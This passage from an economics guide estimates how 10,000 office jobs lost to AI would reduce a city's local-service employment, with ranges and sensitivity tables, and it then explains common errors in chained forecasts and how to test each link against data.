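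There is no good source for the share of missing households. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) found in *Adjusters and Casualties* that displaced workers who lost little pay had adjusted quickly by changing industry, occupation and especially region. The people whose incomes recover best therefore often take their spending elsewhere. Households can also be missing because they never arrive. If a displaced analyst takes a vacancy that someone from another city would have filled, the analyst's income recovers but the city doesn't gain the newcomer's. Each missing household is assumed to reduce spending by the take-home pay of one lost job, which ignores the household's savings and any second income.

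The estimate of the employer's purchases is also mostly guesswork. Suppose each job needed 150 square feet at $50 a square foot, or $7,500 a year in rent. If 23 percent of rent pays for cleaning, repairs and other costs that vary with occupancy, an empty desk removes $1,725 of such work a year. With seven-year leases, employers would have returned about four-sevenths of the space to landlords after four years, so the average loss would be about $1,000 per job. Catering, events and local travel add an assumed $2,000. The total excludes the rent itself because landlords don't count as local services here.

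How much of the savings is spent in the city depends on where the owners live. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimated that US shareholders spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each dollar their shares gain. If the employer replaces a $120,000 salary with $24,000 of AI and pays 25 percent tax on the extra profit, it keeps $72,000 a year, which investors might value at 20 times as much, or $1.44 million. Shareholders would then spend about $46,000 more a year. If 5 percent of that were spent in the city, and 40 percent of that share went to local services, those services would receive about $900 a year. The estimate has a wide range because it assumes that competitors never force the employer to pass the saving on to customers.

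Finally, the analyst must convert lost sales into lost jobs. Mewayz's *Food Services and Drinking Places*, a web page that compiles industry statistics, lists 12.0 million workers and $903 billion of receipts, or about $75,000 per job. FRED's *Revenue for Food Services and Drinking Places, All Establishments, Employer Firms* (2024) gives revenue of $957 billion for 2022, which would be about $80,000 per job with the same number of workers. Prices have risen since then, so the central estimate is $90,000 of lost sales per lost job. This figure is higher in the first year, when businesses may keep staff they don't need. If jobs fall by only 0.7 percent for each 1 percent of lost sales, instead of in proportion as De Fraja and colleagues assumed, the figure is about $130,000.

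In the table, "low" means the value that leads to a small job loss, so the low value is the largest number for benefits, returned savings and sales per job. Each range is meant to leave a 10% chance that the true value lies beyond the low end and a 10% chance that it lies beyond the high end.

| Input | After one year: low, central, high | After five years: low, central, high | Study or assumption |
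|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay (Y) | $78,000, $84,000, $92,000 | The same | Study for the high value |
| Still out of work (u) | 35%, 50%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% | Studies for the one-year low; otherwise assumption |
| Pay cut in new job (c) | 5%, 10%, 20% | 5%, 15%, 36% | Studies for the five-year low and high; otherwise assumption |
| Pay replaced by benefits and severance (b) | 50%, 30%, 15% | None | Assumption |
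| Spending cut per dollar of lost income (m) | 0.24, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 | Studies for one year; assumption for five |
| Workplace spending (k) | $1,500, $2,500, $4,000 | The same | Assumption |
| Share spent on local services (s) | 30%, 40%, 50% | The same | Assumption |
| Missing households (x) | 0%, 3%, 10% | 5%, 15%, 40% | Assumption |
| Employer's local purchases (E) | $300, $1,000, $2,000 | $1,500, $3,000, $6,000 | Assumption |
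| Savings returned (R) | $1,500, $400, $0 | $4,000, $1,000, $0 | Assumption, partly based on a study |
| Later rounds (M) | 1.05, 1.15, 1.30 | 1.15, 1.30, 1.50 | Assumption, based on the invented input-output table |
| Lost sales per job cut (V) | $200,000, $130,000, $90,000 | $120,000, $90,000, $75,000 | Industry figures for five years; assumption for one |

### The central result

| Per office job lost | After one year | After five years |
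|---|---|---|
| Household income still missing | $33,600 | $19,700 |
| Fall in household spending (H) | $10,100 | $14,800 |
| Part that local services lose | $4,800 | $6,100 |
| The same, averaged with missing households | $5,600 | $10,200 |
| Employer's purchases | +$1,000 | +$3,000 |
| Savings returned | −$400 | −$1,000 |
| Local sales lost at first | $6,200 | $12,200 |
| Local sales lost with later rounds | $7,200 | $15,900 |
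| Local jobs lost | 0.055 | 0.176 |

The city loses about 280 local-service jobs by the end of 2027 and about 1,800 by the end of 2031. By then, the average displaced worker has recovered much of the lost income, but the effect per displaced job has tripled. It has grown because savings and severance have run out, contracts and leases have ended, some households have moved away, and businesses have stopped keeping staff they don't need.

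The inputs imply that displaced workers lose 55 percent of their pay in the first year, before counting benefits, which is close to the 60 percent fall in first-year earnings that the Chicago Fed reports. Workplace spending makes up 12 percent of the first-year fall in household spending. In *How Does Unemployment Affect Consumer Spending?*, an early version of their research, Ganong and Noel (2016) attributed a quarter of the drop at job loss to work-related expenses. A lower share is plausible here because these workers earned $120,000, much more than the typical person in that study, and spending on things like work lunches doesn't rise in proportion to pay.

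Many local-service jobs are part-time, so it is useful to express the five-year loss in pay as well. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues multiply the change in spending by the local multiplier and by labour's share of income. In this city, local services lose $159 million of sales a year, including later rounds of lost spending. In the restaurant figures, pay is 31.5 cents per dollar of sales. At that rate, local-service workers lose about $50 million of pay a year.

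### Combining the ranges

Setting every five-year input to its low value gives a gain of about 20 local jobs, and setting every input to its high value gives a loss of 7,600. Both results are very unlikely because they require every guess to be wrong in the same direction.

For a product of independent uncertain factors, the variances of the logarithms add up. The formula here also contains sums, so the rule is only approximate, but an analyst can apply it without a simulation:

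1. Change one input to its high value, leave the rest at their central values and recalculate the result.
2. Take the natural logarithm of the new result divided by the central one.
3. Repeat this for every input, square the logarithms, add them and take the square root.
4. Multiply the central result by e raised to that number.
5. Do the same with the low values, dividing instead of multiplying.

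With 40 percent of households missing, for example, the city loses 2,757 local jobs instead of 1,762, and ln(2,757/1,762) is 0.447. With all the inputs, the square root is 0.685 on the high side and 0.612 on the low side, which correspond to factors of 1.98 and 1.84. The range is therefore from about 960 jobs (1,762/1.84) to about 3,500 (1,762 × 1.98).

But some inputs are linked. In a weak labour market, more people stay out of work, new jobs pay less and more households leave. Varying these three inputs as one widens the range to about 700 to 3,700 jobs. The same method gives 130 to 570 jobs after one year. If the outer values leave one chance in ten on either side, the true figure should fall within these ranges about four times in five. But most of those values, and the odds assigned to them, are judgements.

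A simulation that drew a random value for every input thousands of times would do the sums correctly, but it would not make the inputs more accurate.

### Which inputs matter most

Each line below changes one input and leaves the others at their central values, with 1,760 jobs as the starting point.

| Input | Jobs lost after five years, low value | Jobs lost after five years, high value |
|---|---|---|
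| Missing households | 1,360 | 2,760 |
| Pay cut in new job | 1,480 | 2,350 |
| Lost sales per job cut | 1,320 | 2,110 |
| Share spent on local services | 1,400 | 2,120 |
| Employer's local purchases | 1,550 | 2,200 |
| Savings returned | 1,330 | 1,910 |
| Spending cut per dollar of lost income | 1,520 | 2,000 |
| Later rounds | 1,560 | 2,030 |
| Still out of work | 1,620 | 2,040 |
| Take-home pay | 1,660 | 1,900 |
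| Workplace spending | 1,750 | 1,770 |

An analyst with a week to improve the estimate should spend it on migration, because better tax figures would hardly change the answer. The analyst could look at where people went after earlier layoffs in the same city.

After one year, lost sales per job cut has the largest effect instead, moving the result from 180 to 400, because the result depends heavily on how long businesses keep idle staff. The spending response has the second-largest effect.

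Workplace spending ranks last only because the estimate covers the whole commuting area. The 10,000 workers used to spend $25 million a year near their offices, enough to support about 280 jobs there at $90,000 of spending per job. Most of that spending reappears near their new workplaces.

### Why published multipliers give 5,000 to 50,000

Published multipliers range from about 0.5 to 5 additional local jobs per traded job. For 10,000 traded jobs, that is 5,000 to 50,000 local jobs, well above the central estimate of 1,800 here.

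Most of the difference between 1,800 and 5,000 comes from the displaced workers who stay and find other work. The regressions behind the multipliers compare local-service jobs with the number of traded jobs a city has at the end of a period. If a displaced analyst moves to another traded employer in the same city and fills a newly created job, the regressions show no loss. They measure what happens when a city ends up with 10,000 fewer traded jobs. Setting the share of missing households to 100 percent comes close to that case, and the formula then gives 5,100 local jobs, or 0.51 per office job.

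The same change brings the one-year result closer to the evidence. Bartik and Sotherland estimate 0.4 additional jobs almost immediately, far above the 0.055 here. With all the households missing, the one-year formula gives 0.30. A new plant adds full wages to a city at once, whereas severance and savings limit the initial drop in spending after a layoff.

A standard input-output calculation would also give a figure near 5,000. If households spend 81.8 cents of each dollar of lost pay, the national rate in the US government's model, the loss is

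10,000 × $120,000 × 0.818 × 0.4 × 1.3/$90,000 = 5,700 jobs

This treats all the pay as permanently lost. Bess and Ambargis say that the initial change should be permanent, or at least last long enough to work through the economy, but most displaced workers don't lose their full salary for that long. Bartik and Sotherland recommend testing a project with input-output multipliers cut by a quarter to a third. That would reduce the 5,700 to about 4,000, still more than twice the central estimate.

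Household spending can't explain the multipliers near 5 here either. Even if every displaced household had spent its entire take-home pay on local services and then disappeared, the formula would give only 1.2 local jobs per office job. If the 10,000 jobs were the core of a high-tech cluster, an analyst should model the departure of other firms as a separate scenario. Bartik and Sotherland's estimate of 1.9 for such places would mean 19,000 jobs across all industries, not just local services.

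Promoters' figures need the same check. Promoters of Amazon's planned New York project claimed it would create 170 other jobs in the state for every 100 at the company. Applied to job losses, that ratio implies that losing 10,000 jobs would eliminate another 17,000, far more than the change in spending in this case could cause.

The coal bust of the 1980s is a closer comparison for automation. Its multiplier of 0.35 would give 3,500 jobs, near the top of the range, which is a reason to take the upper half seriously.

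### The same 10,000 jobs in the national total

For the whole country, an analyst can keep the five-year inputs but must change several terms. The table assumes that half of household spending goes to local services somewhere in the country and that, as in the earlier invented split, 26.5 cents of each dollar of saved payroll returns as spending.

| Local-service sales per office job lost | City | Country |
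|---|---|---|
| Lost from displaced workers' households | $5,200 | $7,500 |
| Lost from missing households | $5,000 | $0 |
| Lost from employers' purchases | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Gained from savings spent | −$1,000 | −$15,900 |
| Net loss | $12,200 | −$5,400 |

An estimate for the whole country leaves out the households missing from the city, because they spend their money in another city. If someone didn't move to the city because a displaced resident took the vacancy, and then found no other job, the national estimate should include that person among those out of work. The loss from displaced workers' households is larger nationally because it also includes sales outside the city that residents' spending used to support.

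With the same later rounds, local services across the country would gain about 800 jobs while the city lost 1,800. The national gain depends almost entirely on how much of the savings returns as spending. It disappears if less than 17.5 cents of each saved dollar returns, and the earlier example with unchanged insurance premiums had a return of about 17 cents. The calculation also assumes that governments borrow to replace lost tax and don't cut their own spending. The sign of the national effect is therefore uncertain.

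Later rounds of spending are uncertain as well. They are larger for a country than for a city, because less money leaks out, but a central bank can offset them. It would not respond to 10,000 lost jobs in one city, but it might respond to a million across the country. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculate that a 20 percent rise in share prices would increase total US pay by at least 1.7 percent after two years, provided monetary policy does not respond.

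### Reporting the result

The estimate should carry no more than two significant figures, because 1,762 would suggest a precision it doesn't have. A reader also needs the area, the baseline, the dates, whether the figure is gross or net, and whether it includes the office jobs themselves. The assumption that moves the result most belongs beside the number, where a reader who disagrees with it can see what to change. For this city, the report could put it like this:

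As of December 2026, we estimate that losing 10,000 office jobs to AI during 2027 and 2028 would leave the city and its commuting area with about 1,800 fewer local-service jobs at the end of 2031 than if those office jobs had remained (four-in-five range: 700 to 3,700). This estimate excludes the office jobs themselves and allows for re-employment and savings spent locally. It assumes that 15 percent of the affected households leave or never arrive.

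## Common errors in chained forecasts and how to detect them

A chained forecast predicts a series of effects, each leading to the next. For example, AI replaces office staff, the staff spend less, cafés cut jobs, landlords lose rent, and the city collects less tax. Readers can rarely redo such a forecast, but they can find signs of the usual mistakes in the published figures.

### Counting the same money more than once

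A forecast overstates a city's losses if it counts spending that has only moved to another district. Suppose 300 of the insurer's 500 displaced claims handlers find equally paid office jobs across town. Each used to spend €2,000 a year near the old office and now spends it near the new one. The station district loses €1 million a year, but the city loses only the €400,000 that the other 200 used to spend. A city estimate that still shows €1 million is 2.5 times too high. Readers should distrust any estimated loss that stays the same when the area studied widens from a district to a city.

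Adding workplace spending to household spending is a related mistake. If all 500 handlers stay out of work for a year, their households cut spending by €3.9 million. That figure already includes the €1 million they no longer spend near the office, so a total of €4.9 million is 26 percent too high. Analysts can detect the error by checking for a table that lists lunches and fares on one line and household spending on another, without subtracting the overlap. The error can be harder to see in input-output models, because a Type II multiplier already includes purchases by people who both live and work in the region. Bess and Ambargis tell analysts to leave those purchases out of the initial change.

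Property losses are also easy to double count. Suppose a landlord loses €1 million a year in rent and therefore pays €300,000 less property tax. The landlord bears €700,000 of the loss and the city €300,000. If investors pay 20 times a building's yearly income after property tax, the building loses €14 million in value. Adding the lost rent, value and tax gives €15.3 million, but the whole loss is €1 million a year. Any total that mixes yearly and one-off amounts probably contains this error.

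### Turning lost sales into lost jobs

Some forecasters overstate job losses by dividing lost spending by a service worker's pay. In Bess and Ambargis's university example, $10 million of extra tuition brings restaurants and bars about $403,000 of sales, $128,000 of earnings and 9 jobs, many of them probably part-time. Earnings come to roughly $14,200 a job. Dividing the sales by that figure gives 28 jobs, about three times the actual number, because about two-thirds of a restaurant's sales pay for food, rent and other things besides earnings. To check a forecast, a reader can divide its lost sales by its lost jobs. If the result is close to a service worker's pay, the forecaster has treated all the lost sales as earnings.

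An average ratio can give the wrong job losses even when it is calculated correctly. A café with five staff and €400,000 of sales takes €80,000 per job. If it loses €40,000 of sales, the average implies half a job lost, but the café may keep all five staff because it needs them to cover its opening hours. If it loses €150,000, the average implies about two jobs lost, but the café may close and cut all five. A sign of this error is a ratio of two totals, such as sales per job, applied to a small change. Bess and Ambargis also warn against using multipliers to estimate what a region would lose if an entire industry vanished, because a change that large would alter the economy that the multipliers describe.

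### Stretching a result across places and years

Suppose a study of one city finds that 1,000 displaced households moved elsewhere in the country, taking €28 million of yearly spending with them. Multiplying by 50 similar cities gives a national loss of €1.4 billion, but the actual national loss from these moves is close to zero because the households still spend their money in the country. The local figure can also be too low for a national estimate, because it leaves out effects on suppliers in other cities. A national total that equals the local figure times a population ratio accounts for neither problem.

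Multi-year forecasts often hold prices, rents and policy fixed. Suppose a café that earned €20,000 a year loses €50,000 of sales and saves €20,000 on ingredients. It now loses €10,000 a year, and the forecast assumes it will close by the third year. If the landlord cuts the rent by €15,000 when the lease ends, the café earns €5,000 and stays open. Readers can detect this error by checking whether the last column of a five-year table still uses the first year's rents, interest rates and benefit rules. Policy can change quickly when the forecast loss is unpopular, as when voters around San Francisco approved a new tax to keep their trains running.

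A forecast can also be wrong even when every link in it is right. Suppose automation causes eight losses and eight gains of €2 million each, so the net effect is zero. A forecaster looking for losses finds six of them and one gain, and reports a net loss of €10 million. Someone selling AI could make the same mistake by looking for gains. If every line in a table has the same sign, the forecaster probably stopped looking too early.

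### The arithmetic of five uncertain links

If a forecast has five independent links and each is 70 percent likely, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Sceptics often cite this calculation, but it gives only the probability of the complete story, and one failed link seldom makes the effect zero. If each link adds €2 million of losses whether or not the others hold, the expected loss is €7 million, and the chance of no loss at all is 0.3⁵, or 0.2 percent. Most real chains fall between these cases. If AI replaces no workers, none of the later effects follow. But if it does replace them and the landlord of their former office finds a new tenant, the workers' households are still short of money.

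The links are rarely independent. A recession, for example, would make it harder both for handlers to find work and for landlords to find tenants. If one common cause decided all five links, and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would also have a 70 percent chance. The correct calculation therefore multiplies the probabilities of each link given that the earlier links have held.

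Errors in size follow a similar rule. Suppose an analyst multiplies five factors, and each could be 1.5 times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is

e^(√5 × ln 1.5) = 2.5

Suppose a forecast multiplies five factors, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.5, so a central estimate of €10 million has a range of €4 million to €25 million. If all five err in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the range is €1.3 million to €76 million. Small biases also compound. Rounding each of the five factors up by 10 percent raises the result by 61 percent, even though no single figure looks unreasonable.

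In a forecast chain about AI, the economic links are probably the most uncertain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. An analyst with little time should therefore work on estimates of re-employment or spending before refining a forecast of AI progress.

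Language models may help forecast single links in a chain. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), models read the plans of economic studies and forecast 3,068 results from 39 papers. Their forecast ranges contained the true result about as often as they should have. This is encouraging for questions such as how much a benefit changes spending, but the study didn't test whether a model can forecast a whole chain.

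### When a loop is a spiral

If a loop's feedback gain g is below 1, the total loss is

first round × (1 + g + g² + …) = first round/(1 − g)

| Gain | Total relative to the first round | Rounds needed to reach 90 percent of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |

If each round takes three months, a loop with a gain of 0.9 takes five and a half years to produce about 90% of its total loss. Landlords, employers and central banks would have plenty of time to respond, and their responses would change the gain. The total loss is also very sensitive to the gain when the gain is near 1. A forecaster who can only place the gain between 0.8 and 0.95 gets a total anywhere from 5 to 20 times the first loss.

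Ordinary spending produces a much lower gain. If a café loses €1 of sales and pays its staff 32 cents less, and they spend half their pay locally, the next round of lost sales is 16 cents. Lost orders to local suppliers add to that, while taxes, saving and purchases from outside the area reduce it. For g to reach 1, each lost euro would have to cause the loss of another euro. A forecaster who claims a spiral must therefore show what else pushes the gain near or above 1. In the Citrini memo, companies automate more whenever sales fall. That could raise g, but the size of the increase depends on how strongly they respond, which would have to be estimated.

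Losses can grow from year to year even when no spiral has begun. Suppose new AI displacement causes first-round losses of €100 million, €200 million and €300 million in successive years, and g is only 0.3. Total losses are then €100 million, €230 million and €369 million. The growth comes from the new displacement and would stop if the displacement stopped.

### Why a detailed scenario seems more likely than it is

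Adding a detail to a story can't make it more likely to come true, but people often judge the more detailed story more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second story includes the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for invasion and suspension, and 0.14 percent for suspension alone.

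The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both happening. An experiment with students supports the idea that causal links matter. When asked about a randomly chosen man, 58 percent wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29 percent when the question paired one man's heart attack with another man's age.

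Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) object that sound reasoning involves more than obeying this rule of probability, and that people may be interpreting the question sensibly. Some of the forecasters in Istanbul could have read the question as asking what would happen after an invasion. Even so, their estimates would have given readers the wrong probability.

An analyst can guard against this by estimating the probability of the outcome first, without the story. For example, the analyst could estimate how likely the station district is to lose a tenth of its café jobs by 2031 for any reason. The probability that it loses them because of AI can't be higher. Starting with the outcome also corrects another bias that Tversky and Kahneman describe, the tendency to underrate events that can happen in many separate, individually unlikely ways. The cafés could also lose customers to hybrid work, a new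 canteen or a long closure of the station.

### How economic forecasts have scored

Economists are poor at predicting recessions a year ahead. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. In April of the year before a recession, the average private forecast missed 148 of 153 recessions. By October of the recession year, it still missed 35. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical, so agreement between the two adds little evidence that either is right. Forecasters also underestimated strong booms, which suggests they have trouble predicting growth far from normal.

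Economic forecasters have also raised false alarms. In October 2022 Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a US recession within 12 months at 100 percent, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). In a December 2022 poll reported by Fortune (2023), 58 percent of business economists thought a recession in 2023 more likely than not. No recession followed. One reason for the alarm was the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which had predicted earlier US recessions well. Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) presents research by Chinn and Ferrara that explains the false signal largely by also accounting for the share of income spent on debt payments. An indicator that has worked for decades can therefore fail when something it leaves out changes.

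Forecasters also overrate their own accuracy. The Irish Times (2024) describes a study of 16,559 US economic forecasts in which experts were on average 53 percent confident and right 23 percent of the time. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares squared errors with the variance that forecasters expected. For forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times that variance, so typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times what the forecasters expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead, they if anything overestimated their errors. If an analyst with the same bias as the longer-range forecasters gives a range of half to double the central estimate, a range corrected for that bias would extend to a factor of about 2.7 to 4 each way.

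A forecast may leave out the event that matters. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16 percent named the event that went on to move markets. In December 2026, Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reported that macroeconomists saw little risk of a US recession soon and considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next one. Forecasters' record is a reason to give the timing little weight, but the suggested cause is more useful because forecasts that trace the effects of lost office jobs often leave out the end of the data-centre boom.

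### Dismissing a chain because earlier alarms failed

Recession forecasts can be informative even when most of them are wrong. In the data from An and colleagues, the average forecast predicted 13 recessions in April of the year before, and 5 of them happened. That is 38 percent, while recessions occurred in only 12 percent of all years. A recession was therefore roughly three times as likely when one was forecast, although 13 cases are too few for a precise figure.

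Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

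The research group Epoch AI found smaller errors when it compared a survey's median forecasts with AI's test results at the end of 2025. Most forecasts were fairly close, and the clear miss, on a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that should contain the answer 90 percent of the time, and both optimists and sceptics were too sure of themselves. On one question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

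Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that none has appeared. Their errors about the technology therefore haven't yet made their economic forecasts wrong. Anyone who cites an earlier false alarm against a new forecast should identify which link in the chain failed and show that it would fail again. New York's predicted "doom loop" did not materialise, partly because commercial property provides only about an eighth of the city's tax revenue, which has no bearing on how many claims handlers AI can replace.

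### Giving each link a test

An analyst can make a chained forecast testable by recording, before the data arrive, an indicator, a date and a value that would refute each link. The predicted change must be large enough to distinguish from the indicator's normal variation. Suppose sales in the station district normally drift by 1.5 percent from sales in similar districts. If nearly all customers are office workers, the expected 4.5 percent fall should be visible. If office workers account for only a quarter of sales, the expected fall is 1.25 percent, which normal drift could hide, so seeing no change would not refute the prediction.

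In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) compared a widely quoted index of AI hiring with employment in European countries. The smallest effect they could reliably have detected was 1.8 to 4.5 times the one they estimated in their main sample. The index is also a ratio, so it can rise without any increase in AI hiring. If 100 of 1,000 new hires have AI skills, the share is 10 percent. If total hiring falls to 800 and AI hiring stays at 100, the share rises to 12.5 percent. An analyst should use the underlying counts wherever they are available, but even those can't separate the effect of AI from that of another cause that affects both hiring and employment.

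Card spending data need similar care. The Federal Reserve data that Aladangady and colleagues use explain 92 percent of the monthly variation in growth of a comparable measure of US consumption. But they have no spending categories and record spending by the cardholder's home address, so an analyst can use them to test only the link about household spending. To test the link about the café, the analyst needs payments recorded at the till. The main measure is also average spending per card used that month. If ten people spend $1,000 each and one of them stops using the card, total spending falls by 10 percent but the average doesn't change.

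The table gives possible tests for the invented insurer, which has cut 500 of its 2,000 handlers by the end of 2027. The changes in fares and shop sales are relative to similar districts.

| Link | Indicator | Date | Prediction | Value that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the handlers' work | Payroll records and claims settled | June 2028 | 33 percent more claims per handler | Less than 15 percent more |
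| Fewer people commute | Weekday fares at the station | June 2028 | Down 5 percent | Down less than 2 percent |
| Shops near the office lose sales | Card payments at their tills | June 2028 | Down 4.5 percent | Down less than 1.5 percent |
| Some handlers stay out of work | Payroll records | December 2028 | 100 of the 500 | Fewer than 25 |
| The 500 households spend less | Card and bank records by household | December 2028 | About €2,800 less each in the first year, averaged over all 500, of whom 400 found work after six months | Less than €1,000 each, on the same average |
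| The landlord loses rent | Signed leases | June 2031 | Two of five floors empty | New tenants at the old rent, after inflation |
| The city collects less tax | The building's property tax bill | July 2033 | Lower than for similar full buildings | No lower |

When a link fails its test, the analyst should remove it and everything that depends on it, and keep the rest. If new tenants take the two floors at the old rent, the analyst should remove the lost rent and property tax from the estimate, along with most of the café's losses once the new tenants' staff start buying lunch there. The estimate should still include the income lost by the handlers' households.
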